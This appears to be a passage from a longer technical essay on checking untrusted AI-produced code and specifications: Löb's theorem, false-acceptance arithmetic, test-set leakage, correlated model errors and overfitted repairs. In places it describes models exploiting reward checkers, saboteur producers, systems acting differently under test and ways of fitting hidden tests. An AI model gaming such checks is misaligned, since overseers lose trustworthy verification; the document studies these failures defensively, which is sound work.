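Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ." A standard method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then φ."

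1. Suppose L has a proof. T can verify that proof, so T also proves "L is provable." Put together with L itself, this gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning too, so T proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable."
2. T trusts itself about φ, so it can shorten this to "if L is provable, then φ." But that is just L. So T has proved L.
3. T can verify its new proof, so it proves "L is provable." From this and L, it proves φ.

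Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for this φ, it in effect proves its own consistency, and it follows that T proves 0 = 1.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to a system that rewrites itself. The paper considers an agent that acts only after proving in T that the action serves its goal, and that is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and the same theory. The agent can show that the successor will act only when T proves that the action serves the goal. To approve the successor, it must get from "T proves that the action serves the goal" to "the action serves the goal", for actions that it hasn't examined and may not be clever enough to foresee. Löb's theorem blocks that step. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker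 theory, since a stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent, but then each generation can prove less than the one before, and this can't continue indefinitely.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. In one, trust holds only while an unspecified number stays above zero, and each generation lowers the number by one. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver replaced provability with a weaker notion, "assertibility", and suggested limiting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite. The problem extends beyond theories of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they contain self-referring sentences, and offers two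 weaker logics that do not.

A gate for untrusted artifacts can avoid most of this by keeping the checker fixed and outside the producer's reach. People then justify the checker in a stronger theory than the one it implements. John Harrison did this for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel. *HOL in HOL* (2026) recounts that he proved the kernel sound twice. In one proof, he showed that HOL Light without the axiom that infinitely many objects exist is sound, working inside full HOL Light. In the other, he kept that axiom and worked inside HOL Light plus an axiom postulating a very large universe of objects.

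The stronger theory needs justification too, and no proof can end this regress. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) observes that mathematicians accept strong theories such as standard set theory on intuition and experience. It also notes that, contrary to a common misreading, Gödel's theorem prevents a logic from proving its own consistency but doesn't prevent anyone from proving, in that same logic, that a checker's *code* implements the logic's rules faithfully. In practice, most errors are in the code or in rules that somebody added, as in Special J, and a contradiction in set theory is much less likely.

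The obstacle returns if the producer may replace the checker, but the team can avoid it by proving something weaker than the new checker's soundness. Suppose a model proposes a faster checker for the same logic. The team only needs to prove that every statement the new checker accepts has a proof the old checker would accept. The old logic is strong enough to prove this, and a team that already relied on the old checker takes on no new assumption about truth.

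### The arithmetic of acceptance

Since most practical checks make some mistakes, what a pass is worth depends on their frequency and on what the producer submits. Let *p* be the share of submitted artifacts that are good, *t* the share of good artifacts that the gate accepts, and *f* the share of bad ones that it accepts. Then *pt* of all submissions are good and pass, (1 − *p*)*f* are bad and pass, and

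P(good given pass) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

"Good" here means what the team wants, so even a sound proof checker can have an *f* of nearly 1 for specifications that require only sorted output.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 submissions, with *t* = 0.95 throughout.

| Share good (*p*) | False-acceptance rate (*f*) | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | P(good given pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
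| 0.8 | 0.05 | 7,600 | 100 | 98.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 7,600 | 1,000 | 88.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

In the second row, the check misses half of all bad artifacts, and 88.4% of what it accepts is good, up only modestly from 80% before the check. The third row has a better check but a much worse producer, and an accepted artifact is no more likely to be good than bad. In the last row, the producer is a saboteur who submits only bad artifacts, so every accepted artifact is bad, however strict the check. Only an *f* of exactly zero keeps them all out.

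A pass multiplies the odds that an artifact is good by *t*/*f*. With *p* = 0.8, the odds start at 4 to 1. The check with *f* = 0.05 multiplies them by 19, to 76 to 1, while the check with *f* = 0.5 multiplies them by 1.9, to 7.6 to 1. Halving *t* changes this ratio as much as doubling *f*. But in a usable gate *t* can only vary between, say, 0.5 and 1, whereas *f* can be 0.5 or 0.0005, so *f* usually determines how much a pass raises the odds.

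False rejections matter most when the producer has only one attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed recorded attempts by a coding agent to fix real software faults, with a language model judging each fix. With one attempt per fault, submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of the faults. Submitting only the fixes the judge accepted resolved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to submit. When the producer can try again, a false rejection only delays the result, but a false acceptance ends the search and puts a bad artifact into service.

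### What repeated attempts do

Suppose a producer makes only bad artifacts, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 299 attempts, which a model can make in an afternoon, the chance exceeds 95%.

With a producer who sometimes succeeds, the effect is less obvious. Write *s* for the chance that a single attempt passes, *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Iyengar proves that if a producer makes *N* independent attempts at one task and the gate adopts one of the accepted results at random, the chance of ending up with a good artifact is

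(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The right-hand factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The left-hand factor is the acceptance formula, which does not depend on *N*. So on a single task, more attempts make a pass more likely but don't change the chance that a passing attempt is good, and the chance of success levels off at *pt*/*s*.

Across many tasks, though, allowing more attempts does lower the share of accepted artifacts that are good. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks, on which 90% of attempts are good, and 100 hard ones, on which 1% are, with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05 for both. If the producer has one attempt at each task, the gate accepts about 86 good artifacts and 5 bad ones, so 94% of what it accepts is good. If the producer instead has up to 100 attempts per task, stopping at the first pass, almost every task ends with an accepted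 artifact. About 115 of these are good and 84 are bad, so the good share drops to 58%. It drops because the easy tasks pass early and the extra attempts go to the hard tasks, where nearly everything the producer makes is bad.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed the original tests in HumanEval, a collection of 164 small programming problems, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

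Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong one as a loss, then varied the number of attempts. When the loss was four times the gain, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the score didn't count computing time. When the loss was large enough, the best number was zero. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

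Stroebl and colleagues also point out that no number of retries lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's *accepted* attempts are. Several models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Those models are now old, but the same limit applies to any pair of models that meets this condition. Much of the measured gap came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would shrink it. People wrote the tests used to accept attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when models write them.

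### Why selection pressure raises the false-acceptance rate

*f* is an average over the bad artifacts that a particular producer submits, so it changes when the producer changes. The arithmetic above treats it as a fixed property of the checker.

Suppose that 99 in every 100 bad artifacts have a fault the check always catches, and the other one has a fault it never catches. Then *f*, the share of bad artifacts that pass, is 0.01. If the producer learns from its rejections, and each round of feedback halves the number of visible faults but leaves the hidden ones alone, *f* reaches 0.56 after seven rounds and keeps rising towards 1, even though the checker hasn't changed. This can happen without any intent by the producer, because any process that keeps what passes and discards what fails has this effect. Training a model with the checker's verdict as its reward is a powerful form of this selection,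 and some models trained that way have learned to exploit the checker directly.

Competence alone has a similar effect, because a better programmer makes fewer of the mistakes that simple tests catch. Iyengar measured *f* for the original HumanEval tests across 17 models. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by *f* (rank correlation 0.97).

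This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, because the two measured different things. Iyengar's figure is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, while theirs is the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Suppose 10% of the weak model's programs are good and 90% of the strong model's are, and the tests accept every good one. With Iyengar's rates for *f*, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are good, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass twenty times as often, but it writes far fewer of them. A team that upgrades its model can expect better artifacts on average, but should also expect the old gate to miss a much larger share of the bad ones.

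When a check returns a score instead of a verdict, resetting the pass mark for each model can partly correct the drift. Iyengar looked at 19 models trained to score answers to mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. After he reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did so, which is what chance would give. This correction isn't available for a pass/fail test, which has no pass mark to reset. With either kind of check, an *f* measured on last year's model is a poor guide to the *f* for this year's.

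### Reusing a fixed set of tests

A producer can also learn about the particular cases a gate tests. The same problem occurs in machine learning, where researchers set aside examples to measure a finished model but then reuse them many times. Each use reveals a little about the examples, and later models fit them by accident.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates how an entrant can raise a competition score using only random guesses. In a competition with 1,000 secret yes-or-no answers, the entrant submits many sets of random guesses and receives a score for each. The entrant then keeps the sets that score above half and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 random submissions, the combined entry scores about 57%, and with 1,000 it scores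 about 71%. On new questions it would score 50%, because the guesses are random.

Two remedies from that year limit what each query reveals. Blum and Hardt's scheme announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the secret examples with its score on the public ones. If the two are close, the analyst receives only the public score, and otherwise the secret score with random noise added.

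The same reasoning applies to a gate, where what the producer learns from a rejection matters a great deal. Suppose the hospital team tests each proposed sorting function on 1,000 secret lists, drawn at random from the kind the ward produces, and that a certain bad function fails on 1% of such lists. It passes all 1,000 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000. If the gate returns only "rejected" and the producer stops at its first pass, the producer has seen only rejections before each attempt, so it could have written out the whole sequence of attempts in advance. The chance that any of 100 functions this bad passes is therefore at most 100 in 23,000, or about 0.4%, however the producer chooses them.

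If the gate instead returns a failing list together with the correct output, as helpful software does, the guarantee no longer holds. The producer can copy each reported case into a table, and after at most 1,000 rejections it has a function that passes every test but may be wrong on every other input. Between these extremes, a gate that reports a score, such as the share of mutants a test catches, is open to Blum and Hardt's attack. Reusing the secret lists for many different artifacts also weakens the guarantee, because a mix of passes and failures reveals more than an unbroken run of failures.

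Developers need to know why their work failed. A team can give them detailed feedback on one set of cases and keep another set for a final pass/fail decision. It should replace the second set with fresh cases after using it often.

### When the same mind writes the artifact and the check

Two weak safeguards can make a strong one if they fail independently. If a model misunderstands the task 10% of the time, and the tests independently miss a misunderstanding 10% of the time, only 1% of results should be both wrong and accepted. If the correlation between the two failures is 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If the model writes both the program and the tests from the same misunderstanding, it can reach 10%, which means the tests catch none of the misunderstandings. For example, a model that thinks the alarm function only has to put numbers in order may write one that drops duplicates, and then test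 only whether the output is in order. Running that test with a deterministic program does not make the test any more independent of the model that wrote it.

Using different authors helps less than one would expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea of writing several versions of critical software and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without consulting one another. The versions were good, and six never failed in a million test runs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than if their failures had been independent, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. A later analysis with Susan Brilliant found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the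 same difficult inputs.

Language models have much more in common than those students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable.

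Iyengar's data show how this undermines a panel. Eight models judged 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and for a third of those answers, at least six of the eight accepted the answer. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio *t*/*f* fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so a pass became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Voting amplifies whatever most judges already believe, so it worked better on a set of hard science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges. There, a majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted more correct ones.

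Mixing producers has the same problem. On 128 mathematics problems, the success rates of a Llama model and a Gemma model had a correlation of 0.80, and both almost always failed on the same 38. Splitting the attempts between them added 1.6 percentage points to the success rate, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than its different name suggests, and a team has to measure how much it adds. How often the check catches the faults this producer actually makes is more useful to measure than its average over all faults, which can be high even when both models miss the same ones. Mutants help because a fixed program can create them by mechanical rules, such as deleting a line or swapping two operators, that don't depend on what either model overlooked.

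## Experiments on specifications written by models

A verifier checks whether a program meets its specification, not whether the specification matches what people wanted. If a model misunderstands the task when it writes the specification, the verifier can therefore prove the wrong property. Wang and colleagues give an example from VerusEval, their study of specifications for the Rust verifier Verus. A function is supposed to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification requires the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but doesn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the specification permits the answer [9]. Verus accepts the file because the program returns a list of the right length.

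### Ways to grade a specification

To measure how often this happens, researchers need a test other than the verifier's verdict. The simplest test checks whether a specification accepts known correct pairs of input and output and rejects known wrong ones. For the hospital's sorting function, it should accept [1, 2, 3] as the result for [3, 1, 2] and reject the empty list. The sorted-only specification fails this test because it accepts the empty list, but it would pass if the only wrong output among the examples were [3, 2, 1]. A grader can easily generate wrong outputs by running mutants, which are faulty copies of the program, and keeping the results that differ from the original's. The wrong examples then cover only the faults that the mutation rules produce.

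Tests for vacuity need no examples, but they detect only specifications that exclude every input or allow every output.

Logical comparison with a reference specification covers all inputs. Write P for the generated precondition (which inputs are allowed), Q for the generated postcondition (which outputs are allowed), and P₀ and Q₀ for the reference versions. Wang and colleagues have Verus attempt four proofs:

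- P₀ implies P, so the specification allows every input that the reference allows.
- P implies P₀, so it allows no others.
- Q implies Q₀, so every output it allows is one that the reference allows.
- Q₀ implies Q, so it forbids nothing that the reference allows.

If all four proofs succeed, the two specifications are equivalent. The specification that requires only sorted output would fail the third. But a failed attempt may mean only that the prover did not find a proof that exists, and a successful one is useful only if the reference is correct.

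Clover, a 2024 system for the Dafny language, checks whether a program, its comments and its formal annotations are consistent with one another, without comparing them to a reference. An inconsistency means that at least one of the three contains a mistake. But if the same misreading produced all three, they agree and the check passes.

A grader can also have another model judge the specification. In VerusEval, a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well each specification matched its program. Files that Verus accepted averaged 0.93, but Verus could prove fewer than half of their specifications equivalent to the references.

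### From accepted to correct in VerusEval

Wang and colleagues used 762 programming tasks, each with a reference program and specification. More than half came from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. Five models produced 13,716 files of specifications and proofs through four prompting procedures, with and without worked examples. Verus accepted 7,134 of the files, and 7,081 of those contained a function to assess. The researchers then ran three more checks on the accepted files.

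| Check | Accepted files it flagged |
|---|---|
| Vacuity | 104 |
| Input and output examples | 1,672 |
| Logical comparison with the reference | 3,765 |
| At least one of the three | 3,790 |

Of the files Verus accepted, 2,995 (42.3%) completed all three checks without a flag. The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong. Of the flagged files, 55% failed only the logical comparison, where a flag means that a proof attempt failed. For the other 45% or so, there was stronger evidence of a fault, either a concrete example that the specification got wrong or a proof that it was vacuous. This group contains about 1,700 files, roughly a quarter of everything Verus accepted. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted specifications equivalent to their references, so the true share that match must be between 47% and about 76%.

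Acceptance was still informative, because among files that were well-formed but failed at the proof stage, Verus could prove only 14.5% of the specifications equivalent to the reference. But it was a poor way to choose between models or procedures. DeepSeek-Reasoner got 24 percentage points more of its files accepted than Llama 4 Maverick, with no clear difference in how many specifications matched the reference. With GPT-4o, the procedure with the higher acceptance rate (77.0% against 73.4%) more often wrote postconditions that allow everything (87.4% passed the test for this, against 99.6%). All five models were well behind the best available by October 2026, so these rates are probably out of date. But the gap between acceptance and specification quality doesn't depend on the models being weak, because a looser specification is easier to prove whoever writes it.

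The examples also missed a lot. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the 4,749 accepted files that passed every available example. To find out what the examples miss, Wang and colleagues took specifications known to be equivalent to their references and altered them in known directions.

| Alteration | Altered specifications the examples detected |
|---|---|
| Precondition made stricter | 391 of 394 |
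| Precondition loosened | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition loosened | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition made stricter | 0 of 72 |

The examples caught none of the stricter postconditions because Verus still had to accept each altered file. The program in the file therefore satisfies the stricter postcondition, and the correct outputs in the examples came from a program that presumably behaves the same way. Suppose a collection holds two equally short lists and the program always returns the first. A specification that requires the first would pass every example but reject another correct program that returns the second. Rejecting correct programs is mostly a nuisance. Loosened postconditions are more dangerous because they let bad programs through, and the examples missed nearly a fifth of these postconditions.

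Some misses came from badly chosen examples. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition that a number N be positive. No example revealed the change, because every invalid input in the set also broke the condition that the array have length N. Each invalid input should therefore break just one condition, and each wrong output just one guarantee.

Some of the references were also faulty. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. One reference, for finding the smallest number in an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array, because someone had dropped that requirement when translating it from Dafny. Eleven accepted specifications, from all five models, included the requirement and so failed the comparison. After the researchers repaired the reference, ten of the eleven matched it. The overall defect rate is unknown because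 the 61 were not a random sample. Still, a grader who assumes the reference is correct will sometimes mark a better specification wrong.

### When a failed proof shows nothing

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid both references and hard proofs. They had six models write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems from each problem's description and Python code. As with the experts' specifications, they then had Gemini 3 Pro Preview try to prove that each one accepts concrete input-output pairs. There were about 756 correct pairs per problem, plus 10 wrong pairs made with mutants.

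The design is one-sided. If a specification accepts a pair, the prover finds a proof with some probability *p* that depends on the proof's difficulty. If the specification rejects the pair, the probability is zero, because Rocq won't accept a proof of a falsehood. A proof therefore shows that the specification accepts the pair, but a failed attempt could mean either a bad specification or a low *p*.

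| Model that wrote the specifications | Compiled | Accepts the first correct pair | Accepts every correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

The table is much better evidence for how the models rank than for what share of their specifications are correct. Gemini's specifications scored 28% in the top row, but the experts' own specifications scored only 30% with the same prover, so most of the drop across the table may come from the prover. Even a prover that had an independent 99.9% chance of succeeding on each pair would succeed on all 756 less than half the time.

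In the stage that uses wrong pairs, a weak prover makes specifications look better rather than worse, because a specification passes unless the model proves that it accepts a wrong pair. The model didn't attempt a proof when it judged that a specification rejected a pair. Every specification that had accepted all the correct pairs also passed this stage. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications that accept so many correct pairs are usually precise. That may be true for such simple problems, but the result depends partly on the model's own judgement.

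The researchers also tried to prove full equivalence on the 29 problems where both an expert's and a model's specification had passed. The prover succeeded in both directions for 9, in one direction for 3, and in neither for 17. The researchers inspected the 3 by hand and found that all were equivalent. A failed comparison therefore doesn't always mean that a specification is wrong, and some of the 2,083 VerusEval files with no other fault may be correct.

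Some specifications were plainly wrong. One HumanEval problem is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled, but its condition for being first was faulty. For a list containing the same string twice, the condition reduces to 1 ≤ 0, so the specification rejects every answer, including the correct one. A vacuity test would not detect this error, since the specification works correctly on lists without repeats.

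### Specifications that fail because the model misunderstands the verifier

VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages, tracks which parts of memory each function may use. It needs many annotations unrelated to what the user wants. A 16-line function that adds an item to a list needs 34 lines of annotations in total. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three models annotate 303 C functions, each described in three ways, from plain English to nearly complete formal conditions. VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 results, or 31.4%. The rate was 51% for the simpler memory-handling functions and 11% for functions with loops.

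The researchers then repaired 354 failed results by hand, recording every error. Of 1,652 errors, 23% were mistakes of syntax or type, 6% were errors of logic, and 71% were annotations that were logically fine but insufficient for VeriFast. For example, in one function that merges two heaps, the definition of a heap implies that an empty one has a particular minimum value. A human reader sees this immediately, but VeriFast can use the fact only after an annotation unfolds the definition, and the model had omitted that annotation.

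Most of these rejections are therefore weak evidence of whether the model understood the task. They are false rejections that send the producer back for another attempt, and better tools can remove many of them. VeriFast's automatic mode would have fixed 39% of the errors in folding and unfolding definitions.

A less prominent result from the same study matters more for safety. When the models received the intended behaviour in plain English, 114 of their 909 specifications were weaker than intended, compared with 2 of 1,818 when they received it as formal conditions. The count of 114 is approximate because the English descriptions were ambiguous and reviewers often disagreed about them at first, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. Forbidding the model to edit the conditions would prevent weakening, but Fan and colleagues point out that some programs can't be verified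 without strengthening the conditions.

### Making ambiguity visible

If meaning gets lost in the English, a gate could look for wording that can be read in two ways. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) distinguishes *conformance*, whether a program satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, which a verifier can settle, from *fidelity*, whether that reading means what the English means. No procedure can settle fidelity, but two readings can be compared. In the Formal Context Protocol (FCP), one model splits a request into separate requirements, and two others, working in isolation, each write a formal reading of every requirement. Deterministic tools then search for a behaviour that one reading allows and the other forbids. If they find one, at least one reading is wrong, and the person who made the request gets a concrete example to decide on.

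The tools also check the request for contradictions. In one test, a shop's checkout had to offer free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and adding items could never lower the total. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping and a $50.00 basket costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. FCP found this pair of baskets before anyone had written code. Three Claude models wrote programs for the same request and resolved the conflict in three different ways. Each program passed between 134 and 745 tests written by its own model.

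Across ten such coding tasks, the models' tests passed in all 30 programs, even though the programs contained 33 violations of the requests. That total is less damning than it sounds because Shashank planted a contradiction in every request, so every program had to break some rule. The models mentioned the contradiction in 25 of their 30 summaries, but a gate based only on test results would have missed those warnings.

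The hardware experiments are better evidence. Claude models wrote formal readings of the requirements for four circuit designs, and all 98 readings were well-formed, but only 44 were equivalent to the intended meaning. One model turned the rule that a producer must not add to a full queue into an assumption. Its proofs then covered only cases where nobody ever tries to, and said nothing about the circuit's behaviour when somebody does. Comparison with the second reading exposed this. Shashank measured how several acceptance rules would have performed:

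| Rule for accepting a requirement | Accepted on correct designs | Violations accepted on faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
| One model's reading has a proof | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| Every reading has a proof | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| The readings are equivalent once all other requirements hold, and all have proofs | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
| The readings are equivalent outright | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

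Eliminating false acceptances required sending about 70% of the good results to a person. The third rule's entire advantage over the fourth came from one of the four designs, so it may not hold for other designs.

All 45 disagreements between hardware readings reflected real errors, but agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness. One coding task set a $500 limit on gift cards and gave a $5 bonus for large loads, without saying whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both readers and all three programmers assumed that it did. Shashank had intended the opposite, and FCP certified three violations. Adding a reader told to take the neglected interpretation removed these violations, but it also led FCP to withhold 12 of 87 correct certificates. All the readers and programmers were Claude models, so their agreement was never very independent.

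For short requests, telling the model to ask questions before coding worked as well as FCP. On 60 HumanEval problems that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, this instruction produced a question for about 56. FCP completed a review of 53 and raised a question backed by a solver for 34. FCP does add a concrete example that a person can check.

### Fixing the property before the work arrives

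None of this is necessary if the producer never writes the specification. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) verifies graphics processor (GPU) programs, which models now write faster than experts can review them. Each program replaces a standard operation, such as matrix multiplication, that already has a short reference version in the PyTorch library. The property to prove is always that, for every input *x* and every starting state of the machine that holds *x* in the agreed place, the program finishes without a fault and leaves the reference's result for *x* in the agreed output area. Fixed code generates this statement before any model attempts a proof. The statement also comes with a proof that suitable starting states exist, so it can't be vacuous.

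Models then divide the program into segments and write the proofs, which Lean checks. The strongest of four smaller models, GLM 5.3, verified 10 of 12 basic programs, and Claude Opus 5.5 verified all 5 harder ones. Zhang and colleagues made 42 mutants of programs that LARK had verified, and LARK rejected them all. Ordinary tests can miss some faults of this kind. In one example, a missing line lets one thread overwrite data that another is still reading, but the timing on a given chip may always let the program run correctly.

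The researchers also adapted ten programs from widely used AI software. LARK verified nine and rejected the tenth because two threads could access the same memory cell at once, which the property forbids. The fault is harmless because the program discards the value it reads there.

People still have to trust the model of the GPU, the meaning assigned to each instruction, and the Lean version of each PyTorch operation. An agent wrote the Lean versions, and the researchers tested them against PyTorch but did not prove them correct. People can at least review them once and reuse them for every later program.

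A property fixed in advance can still omit something important. LARK's property treats numbers as exact, so it does not cover rounding errors. Its model of memory has no limits, and the theorem covers only the agreed output area, so a program that computed the right matrix but also overwrote unrelated memory could receive a certificate. This gap is modest if the producer is honest, since other tools can cover it, but a hostile producer would look for such gaps.

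### Guaranteed safe AI and the specification of harm

LARK depends on having a reference. The hospital team has one for sorting, which has a textbook definition, but nobody has a reference program for "no patient comes to harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes the same approach to building safety guarantees for powerful AI. The proposed systems have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

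They argue that testing can't give this assurance, because testers may miss a failure and a capable system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof relative to a model covers situations nobody tried.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the obvious objection to their plan, that writing the specification is the hard part. They say that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist, and they suggest defining harm separately for each setting or using several specifications at once. They also list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. A critic could fairly reply that their plan still has this gap, but in the specification given to the verifier instead of in the AI's goal.

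Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She mainly argues that a specification can conservatively define which states of a particular system are acceptable, without capturing human preferences. In some cases an engineer can skip even this by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, trusted backup and verifying only that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover. She adds that other AI programs could search a specification for surprising consequences, and that most approaches to AI safety face a similar gap, but this one at least lets people inspect the specification.

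These are good answers for the systems Ammann has in mind, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers already know a lot about which states are dangerous. She accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because specifying safety for natural language seems intractable. The experiments above are relevant to her suggestion about AI help. Tools found contradictions and weak conditions, but mostly by comparing a specification with a reference or with a second reading, and the second method failed when both readings contained the same misreading.

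In the discussion below Ammann's reply, one critic called the claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Another pointed out that she wants to contain systems that can exploit human psychology, and asked how anyone would write a specification forbidding that. Ammann partly answers this in her essay. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline, which leaves almost no room for manipulation. The second critic had anticipated this and asked for an estimate of how much valuable work has answers of that kind. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on that proportion, and neither side had a figure for it.

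Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, gave the clearest example of what the method can do without a definition of harm. A machine that makes DNA to order could refuse any sequence not on an approved list, and a proof could show that no software can bypass the refusal. The proof wouldn't show that the sequences on the list are safe, which a biosafety board would have to decide.

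## Experiments on fitting the tests instead of the task

Most software has no formal specification, only a set of tests. The earliest large body of evidence on overfitting to tests comes from automated program repair, which is older than today's language models. In program repair, an untrusted tool produces edits and a test suite checks them. The tool starts with a faulty program that fails at least one test. It makes many edited copies of the program, runs the tests on each, and keeps any edit, or *patch*, that makes them all pass.

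### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg, which generates patches by genetic search, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 faults in large C programs, and another tool, AE, reportedly fixed 54 of the same 105. RSRepair, which searches for patches at random, reportedly fixed all 24 of the faults its developers tried. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches, rebuilt the programs, and compared their output with the correct output on the tools' own test inputs. They then checked whether each patch that produced the correct output actually removed the fault.

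| Tool | Patches examined | Right output on the tool's own test inputs | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only 2 of the 105 faults.

The tools were supposed to accept only patches that passed the tests, but the count fell from 414 to 110 because flawed test scripts had let through patches that gave wrong output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. Of the 155 GenProg patches accepted for libtiff, 137 gave wrong output. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP. A patch that damaged PHP could therefore damage the test script too, and some crashes counted as passes. Only 29 of the 196 accepted PHP patches gave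 the right output.

Most of the patches that did pass were still useless. GenProg produced 110 such patches, and 104 of them were equivalent to deleting code or making a function return early. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its fault, so removing the feature made every test pass. One patch removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which restored an old security hole. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

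Qi and colleagues built a tool named Kali to see how well deletion alone would do. Kali can delete code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return, but it cannot write new logic. With the test scripts corrected, it found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 faults and correct patches for 3. AE had the same results, while GenProg had found passing patches for 18 faults and correct ones for 2.

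The researchers also reran GenProg with the corrected scripts and with new tests that exposed its wrong patches. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none. The stronger tests stopped GenProg from accepting wrong patches but led to no more correct ones, perhaps because GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch. A later tool could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, but GenProg could have constructed only 3 of those patches. Two of the researchers, Long and Rinard, were developing that rival tool, but the team provided a failing test for each patch it judged wrong.

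### Scoring patches on tests the search never saw

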